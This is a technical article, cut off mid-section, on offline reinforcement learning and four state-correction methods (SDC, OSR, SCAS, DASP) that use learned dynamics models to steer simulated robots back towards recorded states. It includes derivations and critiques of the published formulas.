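# Recovery toward the training data in offline reinforcement learning, where dynamics models are least accurate

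## Offline policies, unfamiliar states and learned dynamics

In reinforcement learning, a controller takes actions that change its surroundings, and training adjusts it to collect more reward over time. Usually the controller practises while it learns, and each attempt supplies fresh data. In offline reinforcement learning, an algorithm has to produce a controller using only a fixed set of recordings that some other controller made earlier. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) write in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that this is useful because practice is expensive on a real robot and dangerous in a car or a hospital.

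The finished controller sometimes meets situations that are not in the recordings. Some offline methods therefore train it to steer back towards recorded situations, which is called state correction. These methods choose the steering action using a model of the surroundings learned from the same recordings.

### A walking robot and its recordings

Walker2d is a simulated two-legged robot that walks in a vertical plane. Its state $s$ consists of the height and tilt of the torso, the angle of each joint, and the speeds at which these change. Its action $a$ is the list of torques at the joints. After each action, the simulator computes the next state $s'$ and a reward $r$. *MOORL* (2025), a paper on combining offline with online training, describes the reward for this family of tasks as forward speed minus a penalty for large control inputs.

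A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the controller itself, nowadays a neural network that takes in a state and gives a probability for each action. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ a little below 1. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

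The offline dataset $\mathcal{D}$ consists of transitions $(s,a,r,s')$, each recording one step. The policy that collected them is called the behaviour policy, $\pi_\beta$. It may be a half-trained network, a human operator or a mixture of several controllers, and the learning algorithm often has access only to the transitions, not to the policy itself.

*Recovering from Out-of-sample States via Inverse Dynamics in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Yao and Tan, 2023) shows, in images taken ten steps apart, a Walker2d robot that is hit by an outside force, lands in a posture missing from its training data, and falls. Its policy was trained with Conservative Q-Learning, a widely used offline method that lowers the estimated value of actions missing from the data. This protects the policy against bad actions in recorded states but does not address unrecorded states.

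### How a policy leaves the data

Dataset support is the region of states, or of state-action pairs, that the dataset covers. A state outside it is an unfamiliar state, which most of the papers call "out-of-distribution" or "out-of-sample". *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) formalizes the problem as the existence of a state that the deployed policy reaches with positive density, $d^{\pi}(s)>0$, but that has zero density in the dataset, $d_{\mathcal{D}}(s)=0$.

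If "support" meant only the exact recorded states, almost any robot with continuous joint angles would be outside it, because even a million recorded points leave gaps everywhere and no posture recurs to the last decimal. In practice, the term has to include states close enough to the recorded ones that a network trained on the data still gives sensible outputs, though nobody can draw that boundary exactly.

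Mao and colleagues trace unfamiliar states to three causes, one of which is unsupported actions. A learned policy must deviate from the behaviour policy to improve on it, and a deviation can put the robot in a posture that the behaviour policy never produced.

Chance can also take a policy to unfamiliar states. A recorded action in a recorded state may lead to an outcome missing from the data, or the run may begin somewhere new. *State Deviation Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Shao and colleagues, 2022) gives figures for the starting states of HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. Its start varies in 17 dimensions, each within the range −0.1 to 0.1. The standard datasets for it hold up to 1,000,000 samples but only about 1,000 starting states, because one run lasts 1,000 steps. Halving each of the 17 ranges would divide the possible starts into $2^{17}=131{,}072$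 boxes, and 1,000 starts can occupy fewer than 1 per cent of them.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the robot will very probably begin a test run in a state it has not met. That is right, but the count on its own exaggerates the danger. All the starts lie in one small region, a network may interpolate across it without trouble, and some of the other 999,000 samples may pass close by. Zhang and colleagues themselves call the problem mild for large datasets and place the harm in modest ones. (The smallest standard HalfCheetah dataset has 101,000 samples, hence only about a hundred starts.)

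The remaining cause is outside disturbance, such as wind, a person's hand or the blow to the walking robot. Choosing actions cautiously does not prevent these.

Once a policy leaves the states in its training data, for whatever reason, it is more likely to stray further because it wasn't trained to act there.

### Why constraining actions does not bring the robot back

A typical offline algorithm alternates between two steps. It fits a value function $Q(s,a)$, an estimate of the return that follows from taking action $a$ in state $s$, by making the estimate consistent with the recorded transitions:

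$$\min_Q\ \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s')\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-r-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s')}Q(s',a')\big)^2\Big]$$

Then it moves the policy towards actions with high estimated value, while keeping it within some distance $\epsilon$ of the behaviour policy:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D}}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s)}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad D(\pi,\pi_\beta)\le\epsilon$$

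The constraint is there because $Q$ is unreliable for actions that nobody took, and maximising $Q$ selects whichever of them it overrates. Levine and colleagues explain that constraining actions is enough for this purpose because training evaluates $Q$ only at recorded states, so only the action can be unfamiliar.

But that argument is about training, and both objectives average over states in $\mathcal{D}$. Neither has a term that depends directly on the policy's output for a posture outside the data, so two networks with the same training loss could apply opposite torques there. A network's output for such a posture is a by-product of how it extrapolates.

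Extending the constraint to unfamiliar states would not help much either, since no recorded action exists there for the policy to stay close to. Copying the actions taken in nearby recorded states can even do harm. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with an agent on a grid that moves right in most of the recordings and tends to move up where it runs into a wall. If the agent is slightly off the recorded paths and acts the same way, it ends up far from all of them, even though every move would satisfy an action constraint.

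Action constraints make departures from the training data rarer. Jiang and colleagues cite theoretical work in which limiting how far the policy strays from the behaviour policy also limits how far the visited states drift, though they call the bound very loose. The constraints don't give the robot a way to return to familiar states after a shove.

In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) tested how much behaviour away from the training states matters in practice, using six maze and manipulation tasks. They trained policies offline, continued training them with live practice, and tracked the squared distance between each policy's actions and an expert's. They measured this error on the training states, on held-out states from the same dataset, and on the states the policy visited when it ran. In many of the tasks, practice reduced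 only the error on visited states, which was also the best predictor of performance. The policies were therefore already about as good as they would get on recorded states, and their actions elsewhere limited their performance. The experiment does not separate states far outside the data from states that are merely rare in it, and it did not test returning to the data as a remedy. Park and colleagues add that no method can guarantee good actions in states unlike the recorded ones unless the data has wider coverage or the method makes some assumption about the task's structure.

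### Forward and inverse dynamics models

To return to the training data deliberately, a policy needs a link between actions and their consequences. A dynamics model provides this link, and it can be trained to predict either consequences from actions or actions from consequences.

A forward dynamics model takes a state and an action and predicts the next state. For a walker that is tipping over, an algorithm can feed in different torques, look at the predicted postures, and prefer the torque whose result lies closest to a recorded posture. An inverse dynamics model takes a state and the state that followed and predicts the action in between. Here the algorithm supplies the current posture and a desired next posture, and reads off a torque. Training one can be very simple. *Augmenting Offline Reinforcement Learning with State-only Interactions* (2024) uses the squared error between the recorded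 action and the predicted one, averaged over the dataset:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi)=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\lVert a-f_\phi(s,s')\rVert^2\big]$$

Jiang and colleagues prefer the inverse form because it avoids predicting the next state, which is hard when a state has very many dimensions. They write the inverse model with Bayes' theorem:

$$I(a\mid s,s')=\frac{\pi_\beta(a\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a)}{P(s'\mid s,\pi_\beta)}$$

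$P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the true probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$, and the denominator is that probability averaged over the behaviour policy's actions. Because $\pi_\beta$ is in the numerator, an inverse model reflects the behaviour policy as well as the physics. If two torques would produce the same step, the model favours the one the behaviour policy used more often. For a state outside the data, there are no recordings from which to estimate either factor in the numerator, so an inverse model needs coverage as much as a forward model does.

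### Randomness and missing data

A prediction can be uncertain because the world is random or because the model has too little data. When the walker steps on loose gravel, its foot slides a little differently each time, and more recordings would not change that. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty. If the walker leans at an angle that no recording contains, the outcome may be regular, but the model has no data from which to learn it. This is epistemic uncertainty, and more data would remove it.

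Zhang and colleagues use a forward model that represents the two separately. It is an ensemble, that is, several networks trained for the same job. Each network $i$ outputs a normal distribution instead of a single prediction:

$$p_i(s',r\mid s,a)=\mathcal{N}\big(\mu_i(s,a),\,\Sigma_i(s,a)\big)$$

The spread $\Sigma_i$ within one network represents randomness in the world, while differences between networks represent uncertainty from missing data. Zhang and colleagues use a bootstrap ensemble, in which each network trains on its own random resample of the recordings. The networks' predictions end up close together where recordings are plentiful and tend to scatter where there are none. Levine and colleagues describe the same method for value functions, where an algorithm can subtract the spread among several $Q$ estimates to get a cautious one. Disagreement is only an estimate of the uncertainty,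 because networks of the same design, trained on overlapping data, can extrapolate in the same wrong direction and agree with one another.

### The D4RL benchmark

Most of the published comparisons use D4RL (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020), a collection of datasets paired with simulators for testing policies trained on the data. It remains in use. For example, *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* (2026) evaluates on both of the task groups that matter here.

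The locomotion group has three robots: Walker2d, HalfCheetah and the one-legged Hopper. Each comes with datasets of different quality.

| Dataset | Who collected it | Transitions |
|---|---|---|
| random | an untrained policy | 1 million |
| medium | a policy whose training stopped early | 1 million |
| medium-replay | all the practice up to the medium level | 100,930 (Walker2d), 101,000 (HalfCheetah), 200,920 (Hopper) |
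| medium-expert | medium and expert policies in equal parts | 2 million |

In AntMaze, a four-legged robot with eight joints has to reach a goal in a maze, which comes in three sizes. It earns a reward of 1 at the goal and nothing before. The behaviour policy combined a planner that set waypoints with a trained walking policy that followed them. It often headed for goals other than the test goal, so an offline policy has to join pieces of different routes. Each of the six datasets holds a million transitions, but *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) points out that this kind of planner produces narrow coverage.

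To make tasks comparable, Fu and colleagues convert the average return into a normalised score:

$$\text{score}=100\times\frac{\text{return}-\text{return of a random policy}}{\text{return of an expert}-\text{return of a random policy}}$$

In the locomotion tasks, the expert is a policy trained online, and scores can exceed 100. Zhang and colleagues list 111.9 for plain imitation of the data on Hopper's medium-expert set. In AntMaze, the reference values are 0 and 1, so the score is the percentage of successful runs. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes this percentage from 100 runs.

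These scores measure only reward, so a policy that never leaves the data can score very well. The standard test runs include no shoves, and Fu and colleagues say their benchmark does not explore randomness in the environment in depth. The main sources of unfamiliar states in the benchmark are therefore unsupported actions and varied starting states. Park and colleagues also describe the locomotion tasks as relatively simple and saturated.

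### The difficulty

Reichlin, Marchetti and colleagues (2022, *Back to the Manifold*) built a recovery policy that let a real robot arm finish its task after a push had moved it away from its demonstrations. To learn how commands move the arm, they first recorded a separate 1,741 steps in which it moved as evenly as possible through its workspace. An offline algorithm with a fixed dataset has no such extra data. To choose an action that leads back to the states in its dataset, it must predict what actions do in states the dataset does not cover, and its only dynamics model is learned from that same dataset.

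## How correction methods use a dynamics model

Four published methods train a policy to return to the data, and all four begin by manufacturing an unfamiliar state. They take a recorded state $s$ and add a little random noise to each of its coordinates:

$$\hat s=s+\beta\,\epsilon,\qquad \epsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I)$$

The resulting perturbed state, $\hat s$, represents a walker's posture after a shove, or a starting state absent from the recordings. The small constant $\beta$ sets how far $\hat s$ is from the original state.

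Each method then uses a dynamics model fitted to the dataset to predict the state that follows the policy's action at $\hat s$. It changes the policy until the predicted state matches a recovery target, the next state that the method tries to reach.

A mistake in the model can pass directly into the policy. Suppose a walker leans two degrees too far forward, and one unit of hip torque actually turns the torso back by one degree. If the model predicts two degrees per unit, the policy learns to apply one unit, which brings the predicted lean to zero but leaves a real lean of one degree. If the model has the direction wrong, the policy learns to push the torso further over while the predicted posture still matches the target. The training loss doesn't reveal either mistake because it compares the target with the predicted posture, not the real one. The mistakes also aren't corrected after training,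 since in all four methods the finished controller is only the policy network, which maps a state to an action without using the model.

### Matching the predicted next state to the data

State Deviation Correction (SDC), introduced by Zhang and colleagues in 2022, trains two models on the recordings. The first, $M$, is the ensemble of forward dynamics models described earlier. The second, $U$, generates a next state from the current state without taking an action as input, so its outputs reflect where the behaviour policy tended to go from that state.

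$U$ has to generate varied samples because the data can contain several continuations of one posture. Some walkers may have stepped forward from that posture and others stumbled, and the average of the two outcomes would be a posture that neither group reached. For $U$, Zhang and colleagues use a conditional variational autoencoder, a network that turns the current state and random numbers into a plausible next state, so repeated sampling gives different continuations.

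One round of policy training then runs as follows:

1. The algorithm draws a recorded state $s$ and perturbs it to get $\hat s$.
2. The policy outputs an action $\hat a$ for $\hat s$.
3. $M$ takes $\hat s$ and $\hat a$ and predicts a next state $\hat s'$.
4. $U$ takes the original $s$, without noise, and generates a next state $\bar s'$.
5. The policy's parameters move so as to bring $\hat s'$ closer to $\bar s'$.

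A nudged walker should thus arrive, one step later, where a walker that nobody nudged would have arrived.

For the last step the algorithm works backwards through $M$ with the chain rule. If $\ell$ is the mismatch and $\phi$ stands for the policy's parameters, then for a policy without randomness the update follows

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial\phi}=\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \hat s'}\cdot\frac{\partial M(\hat s,\hat a)}{\partial \hat a}\cdot\frac{\partial \pi_\phi(\hat s)}{\partial\phi}$$

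The middle factor is the model's estimate of how each torque changes each coordinate of the next state. A model can predict the next posture fairly well and still get this estimate wrong, as in the leaning walker example. The parameters of $M$ stay fixed and no gradient passes through $U$, so the update changes only the policy.

Both $M$ and $U$ give random outputs, so SDC compares two small sets of samples, four from each. It measures their difference by maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). This relies on a kernel $k(x,y)$, a similarity score that equals 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart. SDC uses Gaussian kernels, which have the form $k(x,y)=\exp(-\lVert x-y\rVert^2/2h^2)$ with a width $h$. For $n$ samples $x_i$ from $M$ and $m$ samples $y_j$ from $U$,

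$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,i'}k(x_i,x_{i'})-\frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,y_j)+\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{j,j'}k(y_j,y_{j'})$$

The first and last terms are the average similarities within each set, and the middle term subtracts twice the average similarity between the sets. Two identical sets score 0. If all the predictions fell on one point and all the target samples on another, the formula would reduce to $2-2k$, which rises from 0 towards 2 as the points separate. Once the two points are several widths apart, a small movement hardly changes the score, so the policy gets almost no correction. This should seldom happen when the noise is small.

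SDC then maximises value subject to a limit on the average discrepancy:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal D}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s)}[Q(s,a)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal D}\big[\mathrm{MMD}\big(M(\hat s,\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)),\,U(\cdot\mid s)\big)\big]\le\eta$$

Zhang and colleagues set the threshold $\eta$ to 0.05. In the two-point case, a discrepancy of 0.05 means the points are about a twentieth of $h$ apart, so the equivalent tilt in degrees depends on the width of the kernel. The limit applies to the average over the dataset, so a policy can meet it even if it corrects some perturbed states badly.

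In practice the algorithm minimises a single loss with a multiplier $\alpha$:

$$\mathcal L_\pi=-\mathbb{E}[Q(s,a)]+\alpha\,\big(\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{MMD}]-\eta\big)$$

The method raises $\alpha$ while the average discrepancy exceeds 0.05 and lowers it otherwise. The strength of the correction therefore depends on how well the policy already meets this limit, as estimated with $M$.

This term does not stop the value function from overrating actions that are not in the dataset, so SDC trains its two $Q$-networks with Conservative Q-Learning. When Mao and colleagues removed Conservative Q-Learning from SDC, the estimated values diverged early in training.

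The algorithm queries $U$ only at recorded states, so the target side of the comparison stays on the data. It queries $M$ off the data in two respects, because $\hat s$ is new and the action is whatever the policy currently outputs there. Zhang and colleagues expect $M$ to be accurate all the same, since it predicts a single step. In their pseudocode, $M$ and $U$ also train in the same loop as the policy, one batch at a time, which would make the first corrections depend on models that have seen very little data. (Mao and colleagues describe both as trained beforehand.)

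Even without noise, SDC would differ from the action constraints discussed earlier, because it permits an unrecorded action if the predicted outcome resembles a recorded one. This gives the policy more freedom to improve on the behaviour policy, but it means SDC relies on the model to determine which unrecorded actions are safe.

### Reading the action from an inverse model

Out-of-sample State Recovery (OSR), the method of Jiang and colleagues, gives an inverse dynamics model the perturbed state and a recorded next state, and the model returns an action to get from the first to the second. OSR uses neither $M$ nor $U$.

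To train this inverse model, Jiang and colleagues copy each recorded transition $(s,a,r,s')$ and add noise to the copy's first state, which gives $(\hat s,a,r,s')$. They leave $s'$ unchanged because it is the intended destination. The model trains on both the original and perturbed transitions. It is trained to predict the recorded action $a$ from $\tilde s$, which is either $s$ or $\hat s$, and the next state $s'$.

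OSR therefore trains its model on perturbed states, but labels them with the actions recorded at the original states. Action $a$ led from $s$ to $s'$, and the data don't show which action would lead from $\hat s$ to $s'$. For example, suppose a point moves along a line, and its next position is its current position plus the action. In one recording, an action of 1 moves it from 0 to 1. Noise then shifts the starting position to 0.2. An action of 0.8 would now take the point to 1, but the label is still 1, which would take it to 1.2 and leave the displacement of 0.2 uncorrected.

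In the middle of dense data, such errors tend to cancel. Other recordings start at 0.4 and reach 1 with an action of 0.6. Noise shifts some of those starting points to 0.2 as well, so the action labels there average out to the correct action. But the policy needs the correction beyond the edge of the data, where there are no recordings on the far side to balance the error.

The policy then learns to imitate the inverse model. OSR measures the mismatch by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are equal and grows as they differ:

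$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{sr}}=\mathbb{E}_{(\tilde s,s')}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(I(\cdot\mid\tilde s,s')\,\big\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid\tilde s)\big)\Big]$$

Both the inverse model $I$ and the policy output normal distributions, with means $\mu_I,\mu_\pi$ and standard deviations $\sigma_I,\sigma_\pi$. For each dimension of the action, the divergence is

$$\log\frac{\sigma_\pi}{\sigma_I}+\frac{\sigma_I^2+(\mu_I-\mu_\pi)^2}{2\sigma_\pi^2}-\frac12$$

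so minimising it draws the policy's average torque towards the inverse model's. The complete policy loss subtracts the estimated value and adds this term with a weight $\lambda$:

$$\mathcal L_\pi=-\mathbb{E}_{\tilde s}\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\tilde s)}[Q(\tilde s,\hat a)]+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\mathrm{sr}}$$

These formulas differ in two signs from those printed by Jiang and colleagues. They invert the ratio inside the logarithm, which would reward the policy for spreading its actions ever more widely, and put a plus in front of $Q$, which would train the policy towards low-value actions. Both look like errors in the write-up, since neither fits the stated purpose.

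The value term in this loss covers both perturbed and recorded states, although the $Q$-networks train only on recorded transitions. OSR therefore also queries its value function at states outside the data, which SDC does not do when it updates the policy.

Jiang and colleagues prove that, for a perturbed state $\hat s$ close to $s$, following the inverse model is equivalent to matching the distribution of next states that the new policy reaches from $\hat s$ to the distribution that the behaviour policy reaches from $s$. This is SDC's aim with a different distance measure. The proof needs bounded actions and some continuity and positivity assumptions. It also takes as given the inverse model defined by Bayes' theorem, which depends on the true dynamics at $\hat s$.

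A network fitted to the borrowed labels is a different object. If it fitted them perfectly, it would return $p(a\mid\tilde s,s')$, the distribution of labels among training examples with that start and that destination. The policy loss averages this over the destinations that go with $\tilde s$ in the same training set, and the result is

$$\mathbb{E}_{s'\mid\tilde s}\big[p(a\mid\tilde s,s')\big]=p(a\mid\tilde s)$$

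In this limit, the formula no longer depends on the destination and reduces to the mixture of actions that the behaviour policy took in recorded states near $\tilde s$. The correction term therefore amounts to imitation with noise on the input. Copying the actions of nearby states led Zhang and colleagues' grid agent away from its data.

Real networks do not reach that limit. An inverse model may learn from the whole dataset how torques move the body, and so predict a better action at $\hat s$ than its labels there would suggest. $Q$ also influences the policy. But if OSR's correction term does more than noisy imitation, that must come from how the inverse model generalises, which OSR does not test separately.

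A variant, OSR-v, puts the inverse model into the training of the value function instead. It adds a term that raises the estimated value of the inverse model's actions at $\tilde s$ and lowers the value of the policy's own:

$$\min_Q\ \mathbb{E}_{(\tilde s,s')}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{\hat a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\tilde s)}Q(\tilde s,\hat a)-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim I(\cdot\mid\tilde s,s')}Q(\tilde s,a)\Big]$$

The policy then simply maximises $Q$. Jiang and colleagues show that on recorded states this term is equivalent to the penalty in Conservative Q-Learning. OSR-v can therefore drop that penalty, which plain OSR keeps, and so has fewer settings to tune.

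### Preferring the more valuable next states

A dataset from a half-trained walker contains many poor postures, and a policy gains little by returning to those. Mao and colleagues raise this objection to both SDC and OSR, which treat every recorded continuation as an equally good destination. Their own method from 2024, SCAS, favours the better ones. (The name combines state correction with action suppression.)

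Let $N(s'\mid s)$ be the distribution of recorded next states after $s$, and let $V(s)$ be the expected return from state $s$ under the current policy. Mao and colleagues look for a new distribution $N^*$ that has high value but stays close to $N$:

$$\max_{N^*}\ \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim N^*(\cdot\mid s)}[V(s')]-\mathrm{KL}\big(N^*(\cdot\mid s)\,\big\|\,N(\cdot\mid s)\big)$$

The problem has an exact solution:

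$$N^*(s'\mid s)=\frac{\exp(\alpha V(s'))}{Z(s)}\,N(s'\mid s)$$

$Z(s)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. A next state that never followed $s$ in the data has $N=0$ and therefore $N^*=0$, so the weighting changes the probabilities of recorded next states but never adds new ones. A larger $\alpha$ concentrates the target on the best recorded next states.

SCAS trains the policy so that the next states predicted from $\hat s$ match $N^*$, by minimising the KL divergence from $N^*(\cdot\mid s)$ to $M(\cdot\mid\hat s,\pi(\hat s))$. The only part of this divergence that depends on the policy is the average of $-\log M(s'\mid\hat s,\pi(\hat s))$ over $N^*$. Drawing $s$ from the data and $s'$ from $N$ is the same as picking a recorded transition, so this average becomes a weighted average over the dataset. SCAS therefore does not need a generative model like SDC's $U$.

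$Z(s)$ is hard to estimate, and Mao and colleagues replace it with $\exp(\alpha V(s))$. This changes how much each starting state counts, but not which continuations the method prefers from that state. The quantity to maximise is now

$$R_1(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{(s,s')\sim\mathcal D}\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat s}\left[\frac{\exp(\alpha V(s'))}{\exp(\alpha V(s))}\,\log M(s'\mid\hat s,\pi(\hat s))\right]$$

With the published setting of $\alpha=5$, a transition that raises the value by 0.2 gets a weight of $e\approx2.7$, and one that lowers it by 0.2 gets 0.37. Mao and colleagues cap the weight at 50, which a transition reaches when it raises the value by about 0.8.

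The practical version simplifies the model further. $M$ becomes a single network that outputs one predicted next state, trained by squared error on the recorded transitions. The logarithm of a normal density with fixed spread is a constant minus a multiple of the squared distance from its centre, so the term turns into

$$R_2(\pi)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,s')\sim\mathcal D}\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat s}\left[\frac{\exp(\alpha V(s'))}{\exp(\alpha V(s))}\,\big\lVert M(\hat s,\pi(\hat s))-s'\big\rVert^2\right]$$

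and the policy maximises $(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}[Q(s,\pi(s))]+\lambda R_2(\pi)$, with $\lambda=0.25$. Mao and colleagues print $R_2$ without the minus. A policy that maximised the printed expression would look for actions whose predicted outcomes lie as far as possible from the target. The step before it, with the logarithm, has the right sign, so the minus almost certainly went missing in the write-up.

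SCAS trains its dynamics model $M$ for 500,000 gradient steps, then keeps it fixed while the policy trains for a million. As in SDC, the policy update uses the slope of $M$ at a perturbed state and the policy's action. SCAS has only one network where SDC has an ensemble, so it can't use disagreement between models to identify doubtful predictions. Mao and colleagues suggest ensembles as a possible improvement.

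The perturbed states in SCAS differ only slightly from states in the dataset. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.003, and Mao and colleagues normalise the states in nearly all their datasets. If they add the noise after normalising, it shifts each coordinate by roughly 0.3 per cent of its standard deviation. The policy's behaviour after a larger perturbation depends on how the trained network extrapolates from these small corrections.

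SCAS also has no Conservative Q-Learning term. Mao and colleagues argue that their correction term keeps the policy away from unrecorded actions on its own, because a policy gets credit only for reaching next states in the data. For deterministic dynamics they prove that, on recorded states, the best policy under this term is a reweighted behaviour policy:

$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=\frac{1}{Z(s)}\exp\big(\alpha V(M(s,a))\big)\,\pi_\beta(a\mid s)$$

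An action with zero probability under $\pi_\beta$ keeps zero probability here, but the proof treats $M$ as a table of recorded frequencies, in which any transition missing from the dataset has probability zero. A neural network instead predicts a next state even for an unrecorded action, and if that prediction happens to lie near $s'$, the action gets full credit for reaching $s'$.

The experiments support the claim better than the proof does. During training, SCAS's value estimates stayed close to the returns its policy achieved, while SDC's estimates diverged, as did those of OSR without Conservative Q-Learning. The network's predictions were apparently accurate enough on and near the recorded states to constrain the policy there. Mao and colleagues also tried $\lambda=1$, which removes $Q$ from the policy update, and the method still did well on most tasks. The weights are already larger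 for more valuable next states, so the correction term improves the policy by itself.

### Rewarding dense regions

*Variational OOD State Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Jiang and Tan, AAAI 2026) proposes Density-Aware Safety Perception (DASP), the most recent of the four methods. DASP rewards the policy for reaching any region where the data is dense, rather than an individual target. Two of the three researchers also worked on OSR.

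Jiang, Jiang and Tan criticise SDC for tying the policy too closely to the behaviour policy's next states. They also object that the performance of OSR and SCAS is highly sensitive to the accuracy of the dynamics model, which is hard to learn from offline data and prone to compounding errors. In a preprint of the same paper (Jiang, Jiang and Tan, 2025), they had raised this objection only against SCAS and thought it most serious for random dynamics.

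An experiment by Mao and colleagues gives some support to the point about sensitivity. They ran SCAS with copies of its model saved at different stages of training, and returns rose as the model improved, then levelled off. However, they measured accuracy by the model's training loss, which is computed on recorded transitions and doesn't show how large the errors were at perturbed states.

The preprint's point about randomness also applies to SCAS, because a network trained with squared error predicts the average outcome. If a foot slips left half the time and right half the time, the network predicts a position in between, where the foot never lands. The objection about compounding errors is weaker, because errors compound when a model's output goes back in as its next input, and both OSR and SCAS stop after one step.

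DASP's objective is the expected log density of the next state, where $d^{\pi_\beta}$ is the distribution of states that the behaviour policy visits:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s),\;\hat s'\sim P(\cdot\mid\hat s,a)}\big[\log d^{\pi_\beta}(\hat s')\big]$$

Neither the true dynamics $P$ nor the density is available, and DASP approximates both with three connected networks. One encoder, $q_\theta(z\mid s,a)$, compresses a state and an action into a short code $z$. A second encoder, $q_\psi(z\mid s')$, does the same for a next state, and a decoder turns a code back into a next state with mean $\mu_\varphi(z)$. All three train on recorded transitions by minimising

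$$\mathcal L(s,a,s')=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q_\theta(z\mid s,a)}\lVert\mu_\varphi(z)-s'\rVert^2+\mathrm{KL}\big(q_\theta(z\mid s,a)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big)+\mathrm{KL}\big(q_\psi(z\mid s')\,\|\,q_\theta(z\mid s,a)\big)$$

The first term trains the first encoder and the decoder to work together as a forward dynamics model that predicts the next state. The second keeps the codes close to a standard normal distribution. The third makes the code for a state and action agree with the code for the next state. A low loss indicates that the data cover a transition well, and the negative loss serves as an estimate of log density.

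The signs in the printed loss are correct in the 2026 version, which repairs an error in the preprint's last term. But both versions define the policy's reward as the loss itself, passed through a clipping function $f_\tau$, and then maximise it. That would lead the policy towards poorly recorded outcomes. The reward needs a minus:

$$R(\hat s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\hat s'\sim\hat P(\cdot\mid\hat s,a)}\big[f_\tau\big(-\mathcal L(\hat s,a,\hat s')\big)\big]$$

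$\hat P$ is the forward model made of the first encoder and the decoder. The reported numbers fit this reading. The average values of $\exp(R)$ that Jiang, Jiang and Tan publish are all between 0.19 and 0.64, whereas $\exp(\mathcal L)$ could never be below 1 because every term of $\mathcal L$ is zero or positive.

The policy maximises $Q$ plus $\alpha R$, where $\alpha$ is 0.1 for HalfCheetah and Hopper and 0.05 for Walker2d. The clipping stops the reward from growing once the estimated density passes the threshold $\tau$, so the reward does not push the policy toward the densest regions. The $Q$-networks use standard training, without a conservative penalty.

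This design removes the separately trained dynamics model, but it still depends on model accuracy, as do the earlier methods that Jiang, Jiang and Tan criticise for this dependence. Like the models in SDC and SCAS, $\hat P$ trains on the fixed recordings, and the algorithm queries it at a perturbed state with the policy's current action.

The score may also fail to reflect a bad prediction. While the network trains, $s'$ is a recorded state, so the first term of the loss measures a real error. While the policy trains, $\hat s'$ comes from the network itself, so the first term measures only how much the network's predictions differ from one another. The other two terms can respond to an unusual code, but an encoder may well assign an ordinary code to an unfamiliar input. Suppose a walker is toppling and the network, extrapolating from upright postures, predicts that a certain torque will leave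 it standing. Standing postures are common in the data, so the torque gets a high reward even though the walker would fall.

Jiang, Jiang and Tan compared their predictor with the true dynamics. In recorded states, they tried both a well-trained policy's actions and random actions, and computed $\exp(R)$ from the true and the predicted next states. For HalfCheetah, the true next states gave 0.61 for the trained policy's actions and 0.37 for the random ones, and the predicted next states gave 0.64 and 0.38. The match was similar for the other two robots, although the predictor exaggerated the gap between the trained policy's actions and the random ones on all three. The random actions make this a fair test of unfamiliar actions, but the states came from the dataset, so the comparison gives little evidence about accuracy at the perturbed states where DASP uses the predictor.

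Across the four methods, the recovery target varies much more than the place where the algorithm queries its model:

| Method | What the model trains on | Where policy training queries it | Recovery target | Policy update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDC | Forward ensemble $M$: recorded $(s,a,s')$. Generative model $U$: recorded $(s,s')$ | $M$ at $\hat s$ with the policy's action; $U$ at $s$ | Samples from $U$ at $s$ | Raise $Q$ while keeping average MMD at or below 0.05 |
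| OSR | Inverse model: recorded transitions plus noisy copies with the same action labels | At $s$ and $\hat s$, with the recorded $s'$ | The recorded $s'$ | Raise $Q$ and move towards the inverse model's actions |
| SCAS | One forward network: recorded $(s,a,s')$ | At $\hat s$ with the policy's action | The recorded $s'$, weighted by gain in value | Raise $Q$ and reduce the weighted squared distance to $s'$ |
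| DASP | Joint predictor and density model: recorded $(s,a,s')$ | At $\hat s$ with the policy's action, then at its own prediction | Any next state with high enough estimated density | Raise $Q$ plus a clipped density score |

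## Why one-step predictions get worse away from the data

All four methods query a learned model at perturbed states, where the dataset has no true next state to compare with the prediction. Zhang and colleagues rely on predicting only one step ahead. This keeps errors from compounding, but a single prediction can still be badly wrong, because training limits the model's error only on average over the recorded transitions.

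A forward model $g$ typically trains on $N$ recorded transitions by minimising the mean squared error:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert g(s_i,a_i)-s'_i\rVert^2$$

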